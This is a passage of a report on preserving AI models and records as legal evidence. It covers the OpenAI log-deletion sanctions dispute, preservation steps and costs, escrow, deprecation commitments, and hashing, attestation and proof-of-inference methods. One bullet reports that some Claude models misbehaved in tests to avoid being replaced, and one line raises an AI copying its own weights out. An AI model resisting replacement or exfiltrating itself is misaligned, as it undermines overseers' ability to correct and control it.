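| 37(d) | Failing to answer requests or provide a proper witness | Incomplete answers and an unprepared witness |
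| 37(e) | Losing electronic information | Deleting logs that OpenAI had a duty to keep |

To get an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), the publishers must prove that OpenAI meant to deprive them of the logs, and OpenAI can respond that it deleted them routinely or to keep its privacy promises. Under Rule 37(b), which applies when a party disobeys a court order, the publishers cite a decision from the same court that ordinary negligence can be enough. An investigator who obtains a preservation order early may therefore have a much easier case if the evidence later disappears.

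The publishers also invoke the court's inherent authority to punish bad faith. That argument looks stronger for the alleged false statements than for the lost logs, which Rule 37(e) already governs.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, although they would still use individual conversations as examples themselves. They also ask for a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. OpenAI could not dispute that finding, and the judge would tell the jury about it. The publishers also want OpenAI to pay their legal and expert costs. They seek no sanctions against Microsoft, as The New York Times (2026) noted in its report on its own case. If the court granted all of this, the publishers would largely win the argument about ChatGPT's outputs without having to prove it from the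 logs.

### OpenAI's answer and the judge's findings

OpenAI replied in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes the company calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

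OpenAI's earlier filings suggest how it might explain the apparent contradiction over searching. It had told the court that it couldn't search *all* its outputs for any training data, and that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different question from the publishers'. Searching a prepared dataset of 78 million conversations is a smaller job than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But that explanation is harder to reconcile with Monaco's sworn statement, which referred to "a large dataset of output logs".

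The two sides disagree even about a small incident in November 2024. The publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines they were using. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that a setup change requested by the Times wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no data were lost. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

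In her *Opinion and Order* (2026), Judge Wang found that Monaco, who was testifying for the company, was not sufficiently prepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial). She also found that his answers and the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of OpenAI, and she granted the publishers' request for more evidence. She sharply criticised the redactions too. But she doesn't appear to have found that OpenAI broke the preservation order or that it deleted logs to keep them from the publishers. At a hearing in February 2026, she called compliance with the order "an ongoing issue".

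In July Judge Wang told the parties to propose dates for further written arguments on sanctions, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reported. No ruling seems to have followed. The two sides have finished their written arguments on whether Judge Stein should decide fair use without a trial, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

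### No documented case of retraining to hide evidence

A similar dispute over logs involves Meta. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) describes an October filing in which authors said the court had twice ordered Meta to produce records of commands typed on its computers, but Meta had produced none and said it was still looking. The authors asked the court to make Meta say whether it had deleted any.

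No public record appears to show plaintiffs in any AI case obtaining a superseded version of a model to test, or a developer deliberately retraining a model to hide evidence. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. Plaintiffs may have tested old models under confidential terms, and large parts of the OpenAI record are secret. A developer could also describe retraining meant to conceal something as a routine update, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise without the earlier version.

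Copyright plaintiffs may also have had less reason to ask for old models. They mostly need to know what data the model was trained on and what it produced for users, which datasets and logs can show. A family suing over a death has a greater need for the old version, because it has only one person's transcript as evidence.

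## Preserving a model before repairing it

Most of the work of preserving a model takes only hours, but the order matters because an agent's context may disappear within minutes, while the weights will usually still be in storage the next day.

### The order of work

1. Stop deletion. Whoever controls storage suspends every automatic clean-up that could reach the model, its logs and backups, agents' saved memories, or staff messages about the incident. The security and infrastructure teams need the same instruction, since they might otherwise rebuild a server that holds evidence.
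2. Copy the deployed system. Engineers begin with whatever will vanish soonest, such as the context of an agent that is still running. They then copy the system prompt, filters and routing rules, and finally the weights. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit network connection at full speed.
3. Record who did what and when. The record should show who copied each item, from where and at what time, what they couldn't copy, and who ordered the repair and why. It should also include a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that will later show whether the file has changed.
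4. Seal a copy outside the engineering team's control. The people repairing the model shouldn't be able to edit or delete the evidence. The legal department or an outside custodian can hold an encrypted copy in storage that blocks changes until a set date, and require two people to open it. Someone also has to keep the decryption key safe, because losing the key destroys the copy.
5. Test that the copy still runs. Engineers load a duplicate on separate machines, leave the sealed copy alone, and compare the duplicate's answers with those of the live service.
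6. Repair the live service. The repaired model goes into a new location, not over the old files. The developer also keeps the data it used for the repair, so that investigators can see which cases the repair covered.

Engineers should test the saved copy before repairing the model, while they can still compare it with the original service. They should try ordinary questions as well as the conversation that went wrong. A rare fault may not reappear in a short test, but a damaged file or the wrong software will usually spoil ordinary answers too. If the model is an agent, they should test it with recorded or dummy tools, because it might repeat the harm with real ones.

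If a chatbot is encouraging self-harm, its developer can't leave it running while engineers test a copy. The developer can switch the chatbot off at once, move users to an earlier version, or save the current system prompt or filter and then change it.

### What to save

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, at the precision the servers used | Experts test a slightly different model from the one users met |
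| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | The model gets the wrong input and may produce nonsense |
| Inference code (the software that runs the model), with its prompt template and library versions | The weights may not load, or the answers may drift |
| System prompt | A fault that came from the prompt doesn't appear |
| Input and output filters | Experts see answers that users would never have seen |
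| Tools, with their versions and recorded replies | An agent gets different information and takes a different path |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Experts overestimate or underestimate how often the fault occurs |
| Routing rules and logs | Nobody can show which model answered |
| Incident transcript, with times and any hidden text | Experts don't know exactly what to reproduce |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) | Experts test the base model instead of the customised one |
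| Memory state | The model lacks what it had stored about the user |

It is easy to preserve the wrong weights. Developers often train a model at 16-bit precision and convert it to 8-bit or lower for deployment. A developer that archives only the training checkpoint would have to repeat the conversion exactly to recover the model that people used.

Routing rules matter because users may not get the model they choose. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called this a safety measure, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. An expert who tested GPT-4o on a distressed user's messages from that month could be testing a model that never received them.

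Of the records to preserve, a chatbot's memory is the most specific to one person. If a man talked to a chatbot for weeks, its last answer may have depended on notes it had saved about him much earlier. His family could lose those notes by closing his account, so they should ask the developer to copy them first.

### What it costs

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. Amazon's long-standing US list price for standard cloud storage is about $23 per terabyte per month, so one copy costs about $1,400 over five years. Its slowest archive storage costs about $1 per terabyte per month, though retrieval takes hours. A developer that released a new version every week and kept them all in standard storage would pay about $1,200 a month after a year.

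Logs cost more to store. If a service handles a billion conversations a day and each takes 10 kilobytes, a year of logs would take up 3,650 terabytes and cost roughly $80,000 a month. A large developer could afford that too, but it would be storing hundreds of billions of private conversations, and an investigation rarely needs them all. A million conversations, chosen to include those of affected users and a random sample of others, would fit in 10 gigabytes and cost about 23 cents a month.

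Running an old model costs much more than storing it. One terabyte of weights fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, with a little room left for the conversation. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a week of tests costs about $4,000, as much as storing the weights for 14 years. Keeping the model ready all the time would cost about $210,000 a year, and far more if many people used it.

Developers retire models that they could easily store because of the cost of keeping them publicly available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Investigators, however, only need files that somebody can load when a court or regulator asks. In ten years the original chips may be hard to find, so the archive should include source code that engineers can adapt to newer ones. The newer chips would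 round numbers slightly differently, but this matters little for estimating how often a fault occurs.

### When another company holds the weights

A business that builds on someone else's model can save its own part of the system but not the weights. It should at least pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, rather than a general name that the provider can point at newer weights.

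Pinning works only until the provider retires the snapshot. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would switch off that same GPT-4o snapshot and 16 other entries on its model list on 23 October (Digital Matters, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026). Six of the 17 entries were for models customers had fine-tuned. Customers can retrain on a newer base model until 6 January 2027, when OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, but retraining produces a different model, which can't replace the original as evidence.

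In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* warns that changes to consumer apps can come faster. A deployer that learns of an incident should use the remaining time to run the conversation through the pinned version several hundred times and save every answer, because it won't be able to measure how often the fault occurred after the model is shut down.

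The deployer should also keep the identifier that comes with each API response, along with the full request, the time and the model name. The provider can use the identifier to look up its own record of the request, but that record may last only 30 days.

The deployer should therefore write to the provider quickly. The letter should name the model version, dates and request identifiers. It should also ask the provider to suspend deletion of the weights and everything else in the table that it controls, and to confirm in writing what it has kept. In the US, a company outside the dispute generally has no duty to keep evidence just because somebody asks, so a deployer is safer with a preservation clause in its contract. The letter is still useful because, if the provider later becomes a defendant, it will struggle to argue that it didn't know the version mattered.

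### Reasons to delete

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a model may be able to repeat some of it. Removing one person's details from the weights would alter the evidence. But Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. After an incident, a developer could remove the data from its live model and rely on this exception to keep the original sealed. Archiving every version before anything has gone wrong would be harder to justify.

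A company can offer to keep only part of its log data, but if it waits for a judge to decide, it may have to keep everything. The law firm Duane Morris saw the orders about ChatGPT's logs as a warning about sweeping preservation demands, but also as a chance for companies to propose proportionate arrangements that protect privacy.

An order to delete the model itself conflicts more directly with preserving it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used this remedy in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and has used it regularly since. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must delete any model built even partly from unlawful data. The rule applies however little that data contributed to the model, and whether or not the company knew the data was unlawful.

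Wilf-Townsend objects that this penalty can be wildly disproportionate, and argues that courts should consider how culpable the company was, the harm to each side and to third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would do. The same approach could protect evidence, because people injured by the model are third parties. A judge could order the company to stop using the model at once but leave a sealed copy with a custodian until the injured people's cases end. That would still deprive the company of any profit from the data.

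A developer that faces both a deletion order and a duty to preserve should ask the court or agency to resolve the conflict before it deletes anything. Injured people may need to raise the conflict themselves, because a company with an embarrassing model could gladly agree to a settlement that requires destroying it.

Security is the hardest objection to answer. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines Anthropic discovering, some time after releasing a model, that the model is extremely capable at building biological weapons or at hacking. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep its models. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* raises the same worry and recommends qualifying such promises.

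The objection is strongest for the models investigators most need, since a very capable model can cause the worst incidents. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggested storing the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study them until a fixed date for permanent deletion. This seems right for most cases. While a model is in service, its weights are on many networked servers, so keeping a single encrypted copy offline is much less risky than the deployment the developer had already accepted. The deletion date should depend on when the lawsuits and investigations end, and a court should be able to postpone it.

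A model could be so dangerous that even preserving it is too risky. In that case, the developer should let independent experts test the model before deleting it and have a regulator witness the deletion, because the experts' results may afterwards be the only evidence that anyone trusts.

### Who should hold the copy

A sealed copy inside the company is the cheapest option and the only one a developer can arrange on the day of an incident. It protects against careless loss and an engineer acting alone. But senior managers could order the legal department to open the storage and delete the files, and the copy could disappear if the company went out of business.

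Escrow deals with both problems. Businesses already use it for ordinary software. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases the code to the customer if, say, the supplier goes bankrupt. For a model, the custodian could hold the encrypted files while a separate party held the key, so neither could run or leak the model alone. The contract would specify who could get access, such as someone with a court order.

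The drawbacks of escrow are that a second organisation has to protect very valuable files and can't tell whether an encrypted deposit is complete. A developer could hand over the wrong checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, so someone independent needs to watch the developer test the copy and then see those same files go into escrow.

Supervised access means that investigators run their tests on the developer's machines, under agreed rules, without taking the weights. The New York Times's experts searched OpenAI's training data in much this way. Supervised access protects trade secrets and avoids the need for an outside laboratory that can run a trillion-parameter model. But the developer controls the equipment and may see the tests, and investigators can't test an old version that the developer has already lost.

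After a serious incident, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to seal a copy of the model on the first day, put a second in escrow once a lawsuit or investigation looks likely, and let both sides' experts test a duplicate under supervision. For a minor fault that has harmed nobody, the developer's own sealed copy is enough.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has made the clearest public commitment. On 4 November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of all models it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons:

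- In tests, some Claude models misbehaved to avoid replacement, and might do so less if replacement didn't mean deletion.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old ones.
- Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't fully meet the needs of courts and investigators, and providing them with evidence was not among the reasons for it. The promise doesn't mention system prompts, filters, tools or logs. Anthropic also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model, but neither the report nor the interview would let anyone reproduce an incident. It is unclear whether an update that a company withdraws after a few days, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025, would count as a separate released model. The promise excludes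 models with only minor internal use.

Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights, but its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete them. Anthropic also says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had suggested arranging for others to take over the weights in that event, which would be a form of escrow.

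Anthropic hasn't promised that anyone will be able to use the models it keeps. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it isn't committing to do this for every model. An investigator might therefore know that the right weights exist and still need a court order to test them.

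No other major developer seems to have made a similar promise. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported that when OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. His post was about that one model and didn't set a general policy. Companies that publish their weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, don't need a policy for those models, because copies remain on other people's computers. A business's own fine-tuned version of such a model can still disappear, along with its prompts and filters.

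Outsiders can't always be sure that a developer will keep a model, as the case of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when it was already at the centre of several wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Futurism. The removal doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding evidence, since OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told users that the model would stay available through the API. In July a coalition of GPT-4o's admirers asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October, 量子位 reported. The lawsuits probably oblige OpenAI to keep the versions they concern, but OpenAI has made no public promise to keep a model that has harmed people if nobody has sued over it yet.

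## Recording which weights existed and which ones ran

A sealed copy of a model is useful to a court only if someone can show that it is the version that answered the user. It is much harder to show which file produced a particular reply than to show that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, which is easy. People who use commercial chatbots today generally can't check which file produced a reply.

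### Hashing the files

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length number from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit in a terabyte of weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash while keeping the weights secret. An expert who later receives the file can confirm that it is identical to the original by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one.

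A different hash doesn't by itself show that someone retrained the model. Engineers often convert a model to another file format or split it into smaller files, which leaves every weight the same but changes the hash as completely as retraining would. Storing the weights at lower precision for deployment also changes the hash. An expert who finds a mismatch should ask about conversions before suspecting tampering. The developer can help by hashing the model before and after each conversion and keeping the conversion program, so that the expert can rerun it. If no conversion explains the mismatch, the expert has to compare the weights themselves.

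### One hash for a whole model

Large models usually consist of many files. A Merkle tree combines their hashes into a single one, called the root. Suppose a model has eight weight files, with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$. The developer joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one is left:

$$h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad h_{1234}=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{1234}\,\|\,h_{5678})$$

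Here $H$ is the hash function, the double bar means writing one hash after the other, and the other pairs are combined the same way. If someone alters file 3, $h_3$, $h_{34}$, $h_{1234}$ and the root all change, while the other 11 hashes stay the same. An expert who has the original tree can follow the changes down from the root to find the altered file.

The developer can also prove that one file belongs to the model without showing the other files. For file 3, it hands over the file and three sibling hashes, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The expert computes $h_3$ from the file, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, then with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and then with $h_{5678}$ to get the root. If the result matches the root the developer recorded earlier, file 3 was part of the model.

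Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to this proof, so a proof for a billion items needs about 30. Merkle trees are therefore practical for chat logs too. A developer could publish one root for a day's billion conversations and later prove that a disputed conversation was among them without revealing the others. The developer should add a random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who saw a sibling hash could guess a short conversation and check the guess by hashing it.

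### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A hash doesn't show who recorded it or when. The developer therefore signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The developer can also get a trusted timestamp from an independent service, which adds the time to the hash and signs both. The developer then can't backdate the record without that service's help.

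An append-only public log requires less trust in one organisation. The operator can add entries, but outsiders would notice if it changed or removed old ones, because the log is a Merkle tree and the operator keeps publishing its root. Anyone who saved last month's root can check that today's log still contains every entry it had then.

The Model Signing specification from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, treats a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets as one unit. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing software hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

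Developers can sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the software, which signs or verifies a model with one command. Signing through Sigstore adds an entry to an append-only log, and the software checks for that entry whenever someone verifies the model. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises developers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the project, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, which both distribute models, are adopting the specification.

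A manifest covers only the files that the developer lists in it. A signature on Grok's weights alone would still have been valid after someone changed its system prompt in May 2025. A developer that wants to help future investigators should list the whole deployed system and its inference code. If it doesn't want to announce every new version publicly, it can send only the root to a timestamping service and keep the manifest private until a court asks for it.

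### Why the hash has to come first

A hash recorded after an incident can't show which weights existed before the hash was recorded. Suppose again that a man dies on Monday after long conversations with a chatbot, and the developer fine-tunes the model on Wednesday. If the developer first hashes its "old" checkpoint on Friday, an expert can later confirm that the file hasn't changed since Friday. But the file could be the model fine-tuned on Wednesday, saved under the old name. To rule this out, the developer would need to have recorded the hash before the fine-tuning, preferably when it first deployed the model.

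A dishonest developer could still record several models in advance and later produce whichever behaves best. Each log entry should therefore also state where the developer deployed that version, under what name and from what time. The developer could lie in the entry, but it has little reason to before an incident, because it doesn't know which version a court will examine.

Even a complete record of this kind shows only that a file existed by a certain date and that the developer claimed to be using it. It doesn't show that the developer ran the file or used it to answer a particular person. In one week of April 2025, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to at least three different systems, and hashes of all three would not identify which one produced a given reply.

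The simplest remedy is for the server to send a short signed receipt with each reply, containing the time, the root of the deployed system, and hashes of the prompt and reply. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects receipts because the company that signs them is the one whose honesty is in doubt. That is a good reason not to treat a receipt as proof of which model ran. But receipts take almost no effort to produce, and a user who has one can hold the developer to its original account. If the developer's log lists a different version for that time, at least one of its records must be wrong.

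### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from trusted hardware about which code and weights it loaded. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area that encrypts its memory and is meant to keep out even the people who run the machine. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of this kind for language models. Including a fresh challenge, which any real version would need, it works like this:

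1. The processor starts the protected environment and hashes the firmware and program that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The person checking the machine sends a new random number, the challenge.
3. The processor signs the measurements and the challenge with a secret key that should never leave the chip. Without the challenge, the operator could replay an old statement from an honest machine.
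4. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the measurements with those of a program whose source code is public.
5. That program loads the weights, hashes them, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in a public log.
6. When a user sends a prompt, the program returns the reply with a signed statement containing the hash of the model, the prompt and the reply.

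The sixth step ties one request to one set of weights, which a hash alone cannot do. However, the processor measures only the program, and the program hashes the weights. If the program hashed one model and ran another, the signatures would all still be valid. The design therefore depends on experts being able to read the source code, build the program themselves and get the same measurements.

The method can also verify format conversions. A protected environment can convert a model to lower precision and sign the hashes of the original and converted files, which proves that the second came from the first.

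Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a small Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Running the model on similar processors without the enclave's protection cost $2.61, so a little under half of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU and the rest from the protection. They estimate that a finished version on suitable GPUs could cost as little as five times the usual amount.

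NVIDIA has offered such protection, which it calls confidential computing, in its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and settings. Those measurements don't include the weights, so an investigator would also need a statement from the program that loaded them. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which a very large model needs. NVIDIA designed its newer Blackwell chips to remove that limit. Song points out that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run large models.

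Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known service to use attestation on a large scale. Apple publishes measurements of its server software in an append-only log, and the phone sends a request only to servers that can attest that they are running software listed there. Researchers can download and inspect the software.

Apple built the service for privacy, so its servers are designed to keep nothing once they have replied, which makes investigation harder. The system from Schnabl and colleagues likewise starts each session with empty memory and no permanent storage. In such systems, attestation may identify what ran, but only the user can have a record of the conversation. The user's device would therefore need to save each signed statement along with the exchange. Schnabl and colleagues imagine something similar for self-driving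 cars, where an operator could prove in court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

Researchers have broken several kinds of trusted hardware, sometimes by tampering with the memory modules or tapping their connections to the processor. Some of these attacks revealed the keys that sign attestations. Manufacturers have fixed some of the weaknesses with new firmware, for example by checking the memory when the machine starts. Since the measurements include the firmware, a checker can reject machines that lack the fix. But manufacturers have treated some physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to protect against.

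That exclusion is a problem for investigators, because a developer under investigation may own the data centre. Its attestations are more convincing if a separate cloud company runs the machines. It also helps if the user or a public log received the attestations when they were made, because someone who extracts a key later could sign backdated ones. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each side can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights.

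### Proving a reply mathematically

A provider can prove mathematically, without relying on a chip, that particular weights produce a particular reply. It first commits to the weights by publishing a Merkle root or a similar short value. It can then compute a proof for each reply, which anyone can check without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

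A simple example shows how someone can check a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third, $C$. The checker picks a random list of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

For grids with a thousand rows and columns, this takes about 300 times less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$ again. If any number in $C$ is wrong, a random $r$ from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error. Language models consist largely of such multiplications, and modern proof systems extend random checks to the whole computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false claim passing a round of checks at about 1 in 10³¹.

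These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but models normally run with rounding that varies between machines, so the provider has to serve a whole-number version of the model. Solberg made one of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. On a standard text, its first choice of next token differed from the ordinary version's at 13.7% of positions, although its score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell by only 1.4 points. A Sable proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a company that was serving the ordinary version during an incident can't use Sable afterwards to prove what that version did.

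One GPU took 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for 4,096 tokens of Sable's output, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof costs about 6 cents. It covers every token, including the random choices and the decision to stop, but it takes up 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. It is also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights. A company with a secret model therefore couldn't attach one to every reply, but it could perhaps give a few to a court's expert.

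Anthropic and academic researchers released FlashProve, which hides the weights, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says it lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights but uses 16 billion for each token.

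According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks just one token, though an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A developer could therefore remove a harmful last paragraph from its copy of a conversation and prove that the rest was genuine. An investigator would need the user's copy to notice the removal.

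The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, a 2024 system. But a provider would still need dozens of times more computing power to prove every reply than to generate it.

### Proofs for models as they normally run

Song's system avoids the need for a whole-number model. The provider runs its usual software and records intermediate results, then commits to them and proves that a random sample is correct to within normal rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, the chance that $k$ random samples all miss it is

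$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song assumes a dishonest provider might try up to 2⁶⁴ times, which would still give it less than a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance (about one in a trillion) of escaping detection.

However, with these settings, a provider can falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply, and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking whether a company has secretly switched to a cheaper model, but it isn't good enough for an investigator, whose case may depend on a single sentence. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require 691 samples in place of every 105, making the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

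The system has an advantage for investigating incidents because the provider commits to its hidden system prompt as well as its weights. A change like the one to Grok's prompt would therefore require a new public commitment. The proof does not cover separate filter models.

### Checking a reply by running the model again

An expert who has the weights can run the model again and see whether it gives the same results. Rounding usually prevents an exact match, so the expert needs to know how much difference is normal.

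*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) has the provider save small fingerprints of the model's activity as it generates text. For every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output, because rounding disturbs large numbers least. It compresses these numbers and their positions into 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the layer's full output. The expert later feeds the whole conversation through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again token by token, and compares the results with the saved fingerprints. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC always distinguished the right model, prompt and precision from the wrong ones, even when the expert used a different type of GPU from the provider.

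Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as some reductions in precision. They also noticed a more basic weakness, which is that a fingerprint shows that the model processed a text but not that the model wrote it. Someone could invent a conversation, run the model over it and get a genuine fingerprint for the forged transcript.

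Their own method, Token-DiFR, uses the reply itself as evidence. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers all follow from a starting value called the seed. An expert with the same weights and seed can therefore work out which token the model should have picked, and calculate

$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

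In this formula, $t^*$ is the token in the transcript and $\hat t$ is the expert's. The model's score for a token is $\ell$, its random number is $g$, and $T$ is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed which of two nearly tied candidates won, $\delta$ is tiny. A large $\delta$ suggests that a different model or different settings produced the transcript.

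With the right model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. In tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens to detect compression to 4 bits. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, which is more than many conversations contain.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost | What can still pass | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
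| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 70 to 95 times normal running | By default, errors in all but one token | Nobody, given sound cryptography |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal running | Nothing, for the whole-number model | Nobody, given sound cryptography |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with partial tests on larger models | 7.5 minutes on one GPU, with 153 samples | Errors in just under half of the work | Nobody, given sound cryptography |
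| TOPLOC | About 10 billion | One fast rerun and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Small differences, including some reductions in precision | An expert who holds the weights |
| Token-DiFR | 30 billion | One fast rerun | Subtle changes, if the text is short | An expert who holds the weights |

Token-DiFR looks especially useful for testing a copy sealed in escrow. It works on transcripts that users saved long ago, and the provider only needs to have recorded the seed at the time. If the sealed copy doesn't match a user's transcript, somebody may have sealed the wrong checkpoint. Developers should save seeds along with their other settings, because without the seed an expert can still measure how likely the text is under the model, but may need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The seed doesn't matter at temperature zero.

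Karvonen and colleagues tested reduced precision, wrong settings and software bugs, but not a small corrective fine-tune. A careful repair might leave nearly every token unchanged in conversations unrelated to the incident. A match between the sealed copy and a user's old chats about cooking is therefore weak evidence that the copy predates the repair. The incident conversation is a much better test, because the old and repaired models should differ most there.

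Both methods require access to the weights. An outsider who has neither this access nor the provider's cooperation has to rely on statistical tests of the live service.

### Keeping cheap records for later

Nobody can tell in advance which conversations will end in a lawsuit, and generating proofs for all of them would take far too much computation. A provider could instead make a commitment for every reply, which takes little computation, and produce a full proof only when someone disputes a reply.

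Several designs from 2026 use this approach. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider publishes a hash of its model at deployment and sends each user a commitment to the scores behind the reply. The provider stores about a kilobyte per token and proves only a random selection of replies. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* describes a Merkle root of the model's internal features for each request, which takes 224 bytes and slows the service by at most 2.1%. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* lets a provider commit to all of a small Llama model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveal only those along one path through the network. A full zkLLM proof for the same model takes 388 seconds.

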